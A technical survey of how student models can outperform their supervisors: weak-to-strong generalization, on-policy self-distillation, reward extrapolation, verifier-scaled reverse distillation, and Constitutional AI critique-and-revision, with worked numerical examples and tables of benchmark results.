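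Suppose there are two features, with average squared values of 9 and 1. The true weights are (1, 0) and the teacher has learned (1, 0.6), so its error is 1 × 0.6² = 0.36. The student is trained on one input, (3, 1), which the teacher labels 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. Many pairs of weights fit that label, and standard training from zero weights finds the smallest pair, (1.08, 0.36). The student's error is 9 × 0.08² + 1 × 0.36² = 0.19, about half the teacher's. A second input in another direction would determine both weights, and the student would learn the teacher's weights exactly.

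If the single input had been (1, 1), the student would have learned (0.8, 0.8) and done much worse, with an error of 1.00. The results are therefore averages over inputs. On average, the student keeps more of the teacher's weights on features that vary a lot than on features that vary little, where noise tends to outweigh signal. The shortage of labels acts like the smoothing penalty in kernel regression.

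If all features vary equally, the student has no basis for this preference. Its expected error works out as

(m/p) · teacher's error + (1 − m/p) · error of always predicting zero

Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that no gain is possible in this case. Strictly, the student still gains if the teacher is worse than a constant guess of zero, but such a teacher would be of little use.

When the features vary unequally, the number of labels with which a student beats its teacher depends on how unequal the features are and how noisy the teacher's data was. In one simulation with 400 features, students needed about 38 labels to beat their teachers, and the advantage vanished as the number of labels approached 400. With noisier data, students did better than their teachers with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

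In a second model, the teacher and student have separate sets of random features, and the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features. A student with the same number of features can therefore outperform its teacher only when both represent the inputs in the same way.

Language models may decline similarly when trained on too many labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

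Stopping training early can have the same effect as a shortage of labels, as Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Their teacher is a network of limited width that has learned the truth as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide, so it can express all of the teacher's errors, and it reproduces the teacher if training runs to the end. But it learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones, and most of the teacher's error is in the complicated ones. If training stops after the student has learned the simple patterns and before it learns the complicated ones, its error can be as small as the square of the teacher's error, up to a constant factor. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001.

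The squared error is also the best that any stopping time can achieve in this model, and it can't be reached for some targets. A target that mixes simple and complicated patterns may need a different stopping time for each. If part of the target was too complicated for the teacher, that part is missing from the labels, and the student improves by at most a constant factor. The right stopping time depends on the target, which the student doesn't have. The results also rest on an unproved assumption that formulas for Gaussian features carry over to real networks, though simulations agree closely.

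A student that learns new features can improve further on its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial images that contain an easy clue to the class, a hard clue, or both. The linear teacher cannot use the hard clue, so it is right only half the time on images that contain nothing else. But it uses the easy clue to label images with both clues correctly. If there are enough of these images, the student can learn the hard clue from them and then classify images on which the teacher could only guess. With plenty of data, the student reaches near-zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of its training labels. In experiments, training it until it fitted every label brought its error back close to the teacher's.

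### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

A student that drops some kinds of error and keeps others may learn more from a less accurate supervisor. In the plane, the supervisor at (1.3, 0.8) has an error of 0.73, and another at (1.6, 0) has an error of 0.36. The first supervisor's student ends up with an error of 0.09, while the second's keeps the full 0.36.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the general rule for linear students. For the simplest kind, which learns the closest function it can reach,

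student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error the student would have if it trained on true labels. The rest of the supervisor's error has no effect. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but one gives a student error of 3 and the other 6.

The same holds for combining supervisors. Suppose a second supervisor at (0.4, 2), with an error of 4.36, is added to the one at (1.6, 0). Weighting the two by accuracy would give the second almost no weight. But their average is (1, 1), and a student trained on that average matches the truth exactly. Li and Cai prove that the student's error above A can be arbitrarily many times larger with accuracy weighting than with the best weighting.

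Splitting a supervisor's error this way requires true labels. Misfit can be measured from the student's and supervisor's answers alone, but it doesn't show whether the student has improved on the supervisor. For a supervisor at (1.3, 0.8) and a student at (1.3, 0), misfit is 0.64 wherever the truth lies. If the truth is (1, 0), the student's error is 0.64 lower than the supervisor's. If the truth is (1, 0.8), the student's error is 0.64 higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.09. Someone without true labels can't tell these two cases apart, however many unlabelled inputs they have.

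For this kind of student, the exact relation is

gain = misfit − 2 · E[g · (w − s)]

The last average is taken over the product of the truth and the supervisor's disagreement with the student. It is zero if the student can represent the truth, but nobody can tell from the two models' answers whether the student can.

Since only one number is missing, a modest sample of true labels is enough to estimate it. The number of labels needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with the noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many. It doesn't depend on how many features the student has. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 labels were enough to get the sign right 90% of the time when all the comparisons depended on the same missing number. With 256 unrelated comparisons, it took about 750 labels to get every sign right 90% of the time. They tested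 only artificial data, and their proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which is generally not true of a fully fine-tuned language model.

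## Learning from a teacher's token-by-token probabilities

The supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments gave one label per question. A language model's solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and a teacher can supervise each one by giving its own probabilities for what should come next. But a student that trains on text the teacher wrote never practises continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities at each step, as in Zhong and colleagues' household tasks.

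Learning from a teacher's token-by-token probabilities usually requires a second, larger model as the teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead used a copy of the student that has read the solution, a method they call on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The teacher and student have the same abilities and differ mainly in the information they are given.

### How on-policy self-distillation works

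1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt, which OPSD cuts off after 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It receives the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It then reads the student's attempt and gives next-token probabilities at each position, but writes nothing itself.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
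4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the loss and leaves the teacher alone.

Write x for the problem, r for the reference solution and y for an attempt of n tokens, with y₍<t₎ for the part before position t. The loss for one attempt is

L = (1/n) Σ KL( T(· | x, r, y₍<t₎) ‖ S(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

where the sum runs over all n positions. The teacher's probabilities depend on r and the student's do not. This is the forward divergence, which worked best in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. On one mathematics competition, it raised a small model's score from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while the reverse divergence lowered it to 35.0%.

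Suppose the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5. The student has written "f′(x) =" and gives the next token "6" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4. It happens to write "3", which is wrong. The teacher has read the solution and gives the two tokens 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence at this position is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.33

and the update raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to T − S, which is +0.35 for "6" and −0.35 for "3". The student gets a correction at the exact place where it went wrong. A verifier would only have marked the whole attempt as incorrect. An older method called STaR, in which a model trains on its own explanations, would have thrown the attempt away, because it keeps only those that reach the right answer.

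Connectives such as "wait" and "therefore" produced much larger divergences than numbers and operators. To stop them dominating the training, Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token in the vocabulary can add to the loss at each position. The cap prevented a collapse in accuracy, but *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) shows that it has a side effect. A token's term can reach the cap only if the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does, and once the term is over the cap, the loss no longer rewards the student for making that token more probable. With a cap of 0.05, the term for "6" in the example (0.44) is over the cap. Only the term for "3" still responds to the student, and it gets smaller as "3" becomes more probable, so the update would push the student slightly towards its mistake.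 In Hossain and colleagues' measurements, a cap of 0.05 removed 94% to 97% of the positive part of the divergence. In practice, OPSD therefore differs somewhat from the plain imitation that its formula describes.

### How much the student gained

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and tested them on three mathematics competitions. They compared OPSD with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, a verifier marks several attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

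| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns report the highest test scores reached during training, which overstates both methods' performance. OPSD's score at a fixed 100 steps beat GRPO's best only for the smallest model. But OPSD generated fewer tokens, using one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens for GRPO. GRPO also gets no training signal from a problem when its eight attempts are all right or all wrong, and this soon affected more than half of its batches.

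Robert and Qader (2026) advise caution about such comparisons in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method. Each of these competitions has only about 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a single run's score by over three points. Zhao and colleagues averaged twelve attempts per problem, which reduces this noise, but 30 problems is still a small sample. Random training signals have also raised the scores of Qwen models, though not those of two other model families.

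The student becomes better than its teacher would be without the solution. It has also learned more than the text of the solutions, since fine-tuning directly on them made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute that decline to the solutions' concise style, which shortened the models' reasoning.

The solutions were only one source of the gain. Qwen3 can answer directly or reason at length first, which is called thinking mode. During training, Zhao and colleagues turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. Hossain and colleagues found that, in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the thinking-mode format accounted for 55% of the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, the instructions and empty space around the solution for 15%, and the content of the solution for only 30%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the content's share was 17%.

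The teacher also has to be able to use the solution. Zhao and colleagues note on the project's web page that if the model cannot understand a problem, reading the answer does not help it judge the student's steps.

### The student can match only an average

Robotics researchers encountered the main weakness of privileged teachers before language-model researchers did. When a teacher acts on something its student cannot perceive or work out, the student cannot tell when to take each action and learns a mixture of the teacher's actions. Robert and Qader describe a case without this problem, in which a driving program that knew the exact layout of each scene successfully taught another program that had only a camera. The camera's image contained what the teacher knew, so the student could learn to extract it.

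For OPSD, the blend has an exact form. Let h be everything the student can see at some position, namely the problem and the text so far. Let U be what only the teacher can see, T_U the teacher's probabilities, and T̄ their average over all values of U that are compatible with h. Since

log(T_U / S) = log(T_U / T̄) + log(T̄ / S)

taking averages on both sides gives

average KL(T_U ‖ S) = average KL(T_U ‖ T̄) + KL(T̄ ‖ S)

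The first term on the right doesn't contain S, so no amount of training can reduce it. The second is zero when the student equals T̄. The best the student can do is therefore to match the teacher's average. (With the reverse divergence, the target is a geometric average instead.)

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, construct a case in which the averaging removes everything the student could learn from the teacher. The task is to write a string of n bits, and the verifier accepts only the all-zeros and all-ones strings. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 512 for ten bits. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and, at every position, gives probability 1 to the value of its last bit. A string written by the teacher under this rule has identical bits, so the teacher always succeeds.

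Suppose the student learns from this teacher with n = 3 and has written a 1 so far. Half of the attempts that begin this way will end in 0 and half in 1. The teacher's target for the second bit equals the last bit, so the targets average 50/50, which is what the student does already. The same holds at every position, because the last bit is a coin toss regardless of the earlier bits. Individual updates push the student toward 0 or 1, but they cancel on average. The loss stays at ln 2, or 0.69 per bit, and the ten-bit student still succeeds once in 512 attempts.

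The task itself is easy to learn. A teacher that repeated the first bit instead of the last would also succeed every time. The student can see the first bit from the second position on, so it would learn to repeat that bit and would also always succeed. More generally, Feng and colleagues prove that if the averaged change favours tokens after which the student is more likely to succeed, a small enough step in the direction of that change improves the student.

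Ordinary OPSD is less extreme than the bit-string example. Each problem has one fixed reference solution. Hossain and colleagues, who prove the same averaging result, point out that a capable enough student could in principle infer that solution from the problem. The limit applies to whatever the student cannot infer.

### Where the teacher's advantage lies

To find out how much of the teacher's advantage is of this kind, Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's attempts partway and let the model continue, with or without the solution. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

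| Attempt that the model continued | 1.7 billion, without solution | 1.7 billion, with solution | 4 billion, without solution | 4 billion, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally failed | 37% | 77% | 50% | 67% |
| Originally succeeded | 95% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Almost all of the advantage is on failed attempts. The final answer alone raised the small model's recovery rate from 37% to 61%, while an unrelated solution lowered it slightly. So the teacher is most useful where it depends most on information the student lacks. About 70% of the training attempts never reached a verified answer, mostly because they hit the length limit.

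Hossain and colleagues then trained the student only on attempts with a correct final answer, choosing the shortest of up to eight. The teacher usually received one of the student's failed attempts at the same problem instead of the written solution. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters improved by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 percentage points. In the same set-up, plain OPSD improved them by 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points, and GRPO, with the same answer key, improved them by between 0.2 and 0.6.

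The answer key is an outside check, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone, although the key only decides which attempts to train on. For the smallest model, the method also needed about sixteen times as many generated tokens as OPSD. Plain OPSD's decline with model size is less certain than it looks, because the figures come from single training runs. Zhao and colleagues, who trained on more problems, found that the largest model gained 1.6 points at step 100 and 3.0 points at its best.

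Feng and colleagues instead trained the teacher, which sees the solution and the student's complete attempt. It learns to leave the student's probabilities unchanged on correct attempts and, on failed ones, to reach an answer that the verifier accepts while staying close to what the student would write. The student then learns from the trained teacher at the positions in its original attempt. A 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 38.6% to 48.4%, compared with 42.8% under plain OPSD. Showing the teacher the attempt without training the teacher added only 0.6 points to plain OPSD, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the whole method added 0.8 points but lowered one of the three scores.

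### Predicting the gain from the initial gap

The bit strings show that a perfect teacher can be useless. In practice, though, how good the teacher is at the start can still be a good predictor of how much the student will gain. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, trained models on programming problems and varied the extra information given to the teacher, which could be error messages and failed tests from running the student's program, another attempt at the same problem, or only general advice. Before training, they measured how much more accurate the model was with this information than without it.

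For Qwen3-8B, the final gain was about 1.49 times that initial gap, so a context that put the teacher 10 points ahead would predict a gain of about 15 points. A line fitted across six kinds of context explained 95% of the variation in gain. For Olmo-3-7B, the slope was 0.66 and the line explained 99.6% of the variation, but the reported p-value of 0.043 is what a fit to only three points would give. When He and colleagues kept the context fixed and compared four sizes of Qwen3, the slope was 1.51.

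A slope above 1 isn't evidence that the students overtook their teachers. The teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's, so the teacher also improved during training. In the run that He and colleagues plot, the student's accuracy converged to the teacher's. They also measured the gap and the gain with different sampling settings, so the two are not on quite the same scale.

The law lets a developer compare contexts without training on each. It can't hold in general, because in the ten-bit example the gap is 511/512 and the gain is zero. He and colleagues tested kinds of help that a student can evidently learn from, and they tested models with thinking mode switched off.

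### Thinking models get worse

With thinking mode on, self-distillation can lower a model's scores instead of raising them. A thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and may try several approaches, check its steps and go back. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to five such models and tested them on the same three competitions.

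| Thinking model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

When the teachers could see the solution, they wrote much shorter answers and were often more accurate than before, so they were not obviously at fault, and He and colleagues' law would have predicted a gain. The students learned to write shorter answers but did not become more accurate.

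Kaur and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause of the damage. Training attempts ended after 4,096 tokens, whereas the tests allowed nearly 39,000, but this difference does not seem to explain the damage. Under the same training limit, an 8-billion-parameter teacher without the solution raised the smallest student's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%. Giving that teacher the solution lowered the student's accuracy to 35.0%. Switching thinking mode off during training, but on for the test, left Qwen3-4B's accuracy unchanged at 59.0%. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw a full solution. The harm therefore seems to come from training on long reasoning with a teacher that already has the solution.

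Whether the trained models matched the originals also depended on how long they could reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as the originals or better. They fell behind at 32,000 tokens and more, where the originals made good use of the extra length.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that the teacher suppresses forks, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues had described in programs. A model that knows the solution has no need to explore. The median share of forks in a thinking model's text fell from 8.3% when the teacher was given no context to 3.5% when it was given a full solution. In one attempt that eventually reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" to correct itself. The informed teacher's probability for that word was about 330,000 times lower than the student's (a log-ratio of −12.7).

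The trained models did express less doubt. Per thousand tokens, checking words such as "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35, backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. These changes are small compared with a drop in accuracy of up to 17%, although the words are only a rough sign of where a model reconsiders. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause.

Robert and Qader collect related explanations from other researchers. One starts from the signal at each token, which for identical models is

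log [ p(token | problem, solution, text so far) / p(token | problem, text so far) ]

This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for tokens such as "wait" or "maybe", which are less useful when the answer is available. A second explanation applies when the teacher is given one of the model's own correct attempts. That attempt usually follows the model's most common approach, so common approaches become more common and rare correct ones disappear. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

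The harm may not be inevitable. Feng and colleagues also trained in thinking mode, and they report a gain of 4.2 points from plain OPSD. They used the capped forward divergence, whereas Kaur and colleagues used a mixture of the two directions. Such a mixture did worse than the forward divergence in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, so the choice of loss may explain part of the disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about what the teacher should see. Kaur and colleagues found that showing it only the final answer was safer than showing it a full solution. Robert and Qader rank the answer alone as the riskiest choice, because the student cannot reconstruct the steps that lead to it. They cite an experiment with a larger teacher in which showing the answer alone did worse than giving the teacher no privileged information, and hints about the steps did best. The teacher can also be shown comments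 from a critic.

### Going further than the teacher went

OPSD trains the student to match its teacher's probabilities. Suppose instead that the teacher is the result of successful reinforcement learning, and that a copy from before that training, the reference model, is still available. The difference between their probabilities shows what the training changed. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the student to go beyond the teacher in the same direction, a method they call reward extrapolation.

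Write R for the reference model's probabilities. The student maximizes, over its own outputs y, the average of

λ · log [T(y) / R(y)] − log [S(y) / R(y)]

The first term rewards outputs that the teacher's training made more likely. The second, averaged over the student's outputs, is the reverse divergence between student and reference, which keeps the student from moving too far. With λ = 1, R cancels and what remains is ordinary on-policy distillation. For any λ, the best student is

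S(y) ∝ R(y) · [T(y) / R(y)]^λ

so a factor above 1 exaggerates the teacher's change. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. The teacher's training has multiplied the odds by 4. With λ = 1.25, the student multiplies them by 4^1.25 = 5.7, which gives 85% and 15%. The table shows the probability of the right answer in this case and two others.

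| Change in the teacher | Reference | Teacher | Student, λ = 1.25 | Student, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the right answer | 50% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Towards the wrong answer | 50% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Less confident in the right answer | 90% | 80% | 77% | 73% |

The student cannot tell the rows apart. Where the teacher's training introduced an error, extrapolation makes the error worse, even in the last row, where the teacher still prefers the right answer.

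There is still reason to expect extrapolation to help on average. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the reference. If training reaches its optimum for a reward ρ, the teacher's distribution is proportional to R · exp(ρ/β), and the extrapolated student's to R · exp(λρ/β). Setting λ = 1.25 therefore has the same effect as reducing β by a fifth, which helps if the teacher moved in a good direction but not far enough.

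Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one teacher with reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled each into the original model.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

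With λ = 1, the student roughly equalled its teacher, as expected from the ceiling argument, and with λ = 1.25 it did slightly better. A single student that learned from both teachers also beat each in its own subject, scoring 47.7% and 62.0%. Yang and colleagues tested whether more reinforcement learning would have improved the mathematics teacher as much. After 100 more steps, the teacher scored 46.9%, still below the student's score after only 50 steps of distillation.

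The margins are small, and the researchers chose 1.25 after trying several factors on these same benchmarks. A factor of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. The researchers suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose T/R is very large for reasons unrelated to correctness.

Extrapolation did not make up for a large difference in size. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6% on mathematics after ordinary distillation and 45.3% with extrapolation, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%. The reference was the student's own starting point, so the ratio T/R combined what the teacher had learned in training with every other difference between a large model and a small one. In a separate experiment where the teacher's earlier version was available, using it as the reference gave better results.

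### A weak teacher that only amplifies

A weak teacher's change is a less reliable guide for a stronger student. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to determine what the student should learn and use the teacher only to speed up that learning.

At each position in the student's attempt, reinforcement learning with a verifier produces an update g, a list of numbers that says how much to raise or lower the score of each possible next token. The weak teacher and its reference model read the same text, and the difference between their scores gives a direction d of length 1. The method splits g into a part along d and a part at right angles to it, and enlarges only the first:

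g̃ = g + λ (d · g) d

Suppose there are only two dimensions, g = (3, 4), and training moved the teacher along the first axis, so d = (1, 0). With λ = 0.5, the value Park and colleagues use, the new update is (4.5, 4).

If the teacher had moved in the opposite direction, d would be (−1, 0) and d · g would be −3. The minus signs cancel, so the update is still (4.5, 4). The weak teacher therefore only indicates which distinctions between tokens matter, and the verifier determines which side of them is right. The sign of d does matter early in training, because the method phases in the amplification of updates that oppose the teacher. If g is zero, the update is also zero, so the teacher can't move the student on its own. In reward extrapolation, by contrast, the teacher's errors are part of the target.

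Park and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task, each time with a teacher about half the student's size. Each trained student's score is an average over five points during training, so it reflects how quickly the student learned as well as its final quality.

| | Mathematics | Logic and number puzzles | Programming | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
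| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| Matching the teacher | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Students trained to match the teacher improved quickly, then levelled off near its score. Students trained with reverse distillation improved as quickly at first and kept improving. They reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO needed. On one type of logic puzzle, a teacher that was right only 29% of the time helped its student reach about 88% accuracy.

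Two rival methods make the weak teacher's change the student's objective. On one mathematics competition and two kinds of puzzle, they averaged 37.8 and 49.2. GRPO, which ignores the teacher, averaged 45.4, and reverse distillation, which uses the teacher's change only to scale the verifier's updates, averaged 60.8. Using the change as the objective therefore did not reliably improve on ignoring the teacher, but using it to scale the updates clearly helped.

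The student can surpass the teacher because of the verifier and the student's own capacity, since GRPO has both and also overtook the teacher in mathematics. Amplification doesn't change where the verifier's updates vanish, so in theory it affects how fast the student learns more than what it can eventually learn. It would also make the student learn any wrong answers that the verifier accepts faster.

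The teacher can only scale an existing update, so it cannot help when the verifier provides none. Park and colleagues observed this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose answers to logic puzzles were mostly invalid. In most groups of attempts, every answer received the same mark, so the update was zero. The student still learned faster than with GRPO, but only from the few groups in which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

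## Learning from critiques and revisions

When a verifier marks every attempt wrong, the policy can't learn from the scores, but it might still learn from a comment or a revision. A comment such as "You forgot the case where x is negative" can help the policy solve a problem even if the critic could not solve it. Training on the improved answers can then teach the policy to give them without help.

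### Answer, critique, revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this idea to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended an app.

1. The helpful model answers the request.
2. It receives an instruction to find ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and writes a critique. In the wifi example, the critique was that breaking in invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
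3. It receives an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advised against breaking in.
4. A pretrained model trains on the request and the revised answer, without seeing the critique.

The instructions for steps 2 and 3 together make up a principle, and the 16 principles make up the "constitution". Each revision used a principle drawn at random. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers also showed it examples of both.

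The model revised its answer to each of 182,831 requests four times, and the policy trained on all of these revisions, about 731,000 in total. To keep the policy useful, Bai and colleagues also trained it on about 271,000 of the helpful model's unrevised answers to ordinary requests. A second stage trained the resulting policy further, with another model's preferences between answers as the reward.

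Even before that second stage, crowdworkers judged the policy more harmless, though less helpful, than the helpful model that wrote the revisions. The training targets explain both results. The policy learned from revised answers to harmful requests, which were better than the helpful model's first attempts, but from unrevised answers to ordinary requests, which it could at best match.

The only outside information the revisions added was a few sentences of instruction. The helpful model already had the information that breaking into a network may be illegal. Its training had rewarded helpfulness, so it used that information only when given a principle that required it.

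### More revisions, with and without critiques

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of each revision with preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with every revision from the first to the fourth, while the helpfulness score fell. The score from a model trained on both kinds of judgment also rose each time. The researchers warn that such scores are less reliable at the high end, so the later gains are the least certain. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later ones only sometimes improved on it. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score.

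Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models' revisions scored better when they followed a critique, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. Most of the benefit for large models therefore seems to have come from a second attempt with an instruction to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

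### Where revision stops helping

Fine-tuning on revised answers makes the policy's first answers more like the revised ones. Once the first answers are just as good, another round of training does not improve them.

Suppose a policy answers a fraction p of questions correctly. The reviser corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers but spoils a fraction b of the right ones. If the policy learns to reproduce the revised answers exactly, its new accuracy is

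p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a policy that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60%, then 66%, then 69.6% over three rounds. It approaches f/(f + b) = 75%, where the reviser spoils as many answers as it corrects. A policy that starts at 90% has mostly right answers, so the same reviser spoils more than it corrects and lowers accuracy to 84% in one round.

The formula does not include the reviser's own accuracy, so the policy can end up better at the task than its reviser. A reviser that would score 60% by itself could lift the policy to 75% if it corrected and spoiled answers at these rates. The rates are unlikely to stay constant in practice, because the errors that are easy to notice disappear first and f then falls. That would fit with the first revision producing most of the improvement in Constitutional AI.

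If the trainers have an answer key and discard every revised answer that is wrong, answers that revision spoiled never become training targets. The policy can then keep improving until the only questions it still gets wrong are those that revision never gets right. Constitutional AI did not filter revisions this way.

### A fault that the reviser introduced

Revision can also introduce new errors. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest. In the first stage, the model revised its own answers to harmful questions and trained on about 10,000 of the revised answers. In the second, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers to each of about 5,000 questions, and the model trained on those choices.

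Afterwards, requests designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%. The average score for helpfulness in conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a drop from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

The final model also showed signs of collapse, ending some answers by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat emojis at the end of an answer and extended the pattern to whole sentences. This error was systematic, so training on more revisions of the same kind would not have averaged it out. The principles concerned harm, so they gave the reviser no reason to remove emojis.

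Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like reasoning, is an ability that emerges only in larger models. The experiment is too small to establish this, because it tested only one model size, and the larger model used for comparison also differed in its data and second stage of training. Zhang also suggests having a stronger model clean the revisions before training, but did not test this. If cleaning them stopped the repetition, the cause would be poor data more than small model size. The scores compare only the starting and final models, so they don't show how much of the safety gain came from the revisions and how much from GPT-4o's choices.

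### A policy that competes with its reviser

Constitutional AI always uses the revision as the target, however good the policy's own answer has become. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, instead let the policy's answers compete with the rewritten ones. They did this in pretraining with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, but the same idea would work in fine-tuning.

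Self-improving pretraining splits a document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. Candidates for the continuation can include the original text, a rewrite by a fixed, fully trained model, and one or more attempts by the policy. A fixed judge compares the candidates, and the policy then learns either to imitate the best one or to make it more likely relative to the worst. In the safety experiments, the rewriter and the judge were both fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

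At the start, the policy's attempts are poor and the judge mostly chooses the original or the rewrite. As training continues, the judge chooses the policy's attempts more often, whether the policy started from random weights or had earlier pretraining. Tan and colleagues plot this trend but do not name a step at which the attempts overtake the rewrites. The share of wins also depends on the number of candidates. If 16 attempts compete with one other text and all 17 are equally good, an attempt will win 94% of the time.

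A more informative test is whether the policy learns more when the judge is free to choose its attempts. The table shows results for a policy that had already been pretrained. The win rate is how often another model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred the policy's continuation after this training to one from before it, so 50% means no change.

| What the policy learned from | Win rate, ordinary openings | Win rate, unsafe openings | Safety score |
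|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Imitating every rewrite | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Contrast, rewrite always preferred to one attempt | 53.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Contrast, judge chooses between rewrite and one attempt | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| Contrast, judge ranks 16 attempts | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| The same, plus the original text | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
| The same, plus the original text and a rewrite | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |

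The third and fourth rows of results differ only in whether the judge could prefer the policy's attempt to the rewrite. Allowing this raised all three scores by 4 to 7 points, so some of the policy's attempts must have been better targets than the rewrites, at least as measured by these tests. When the judge could choose from 16 attempts and the original text, all three scores were slightly lower if a rewrite was added, so the policy no longer needed the reviser, though it still needed the judge.

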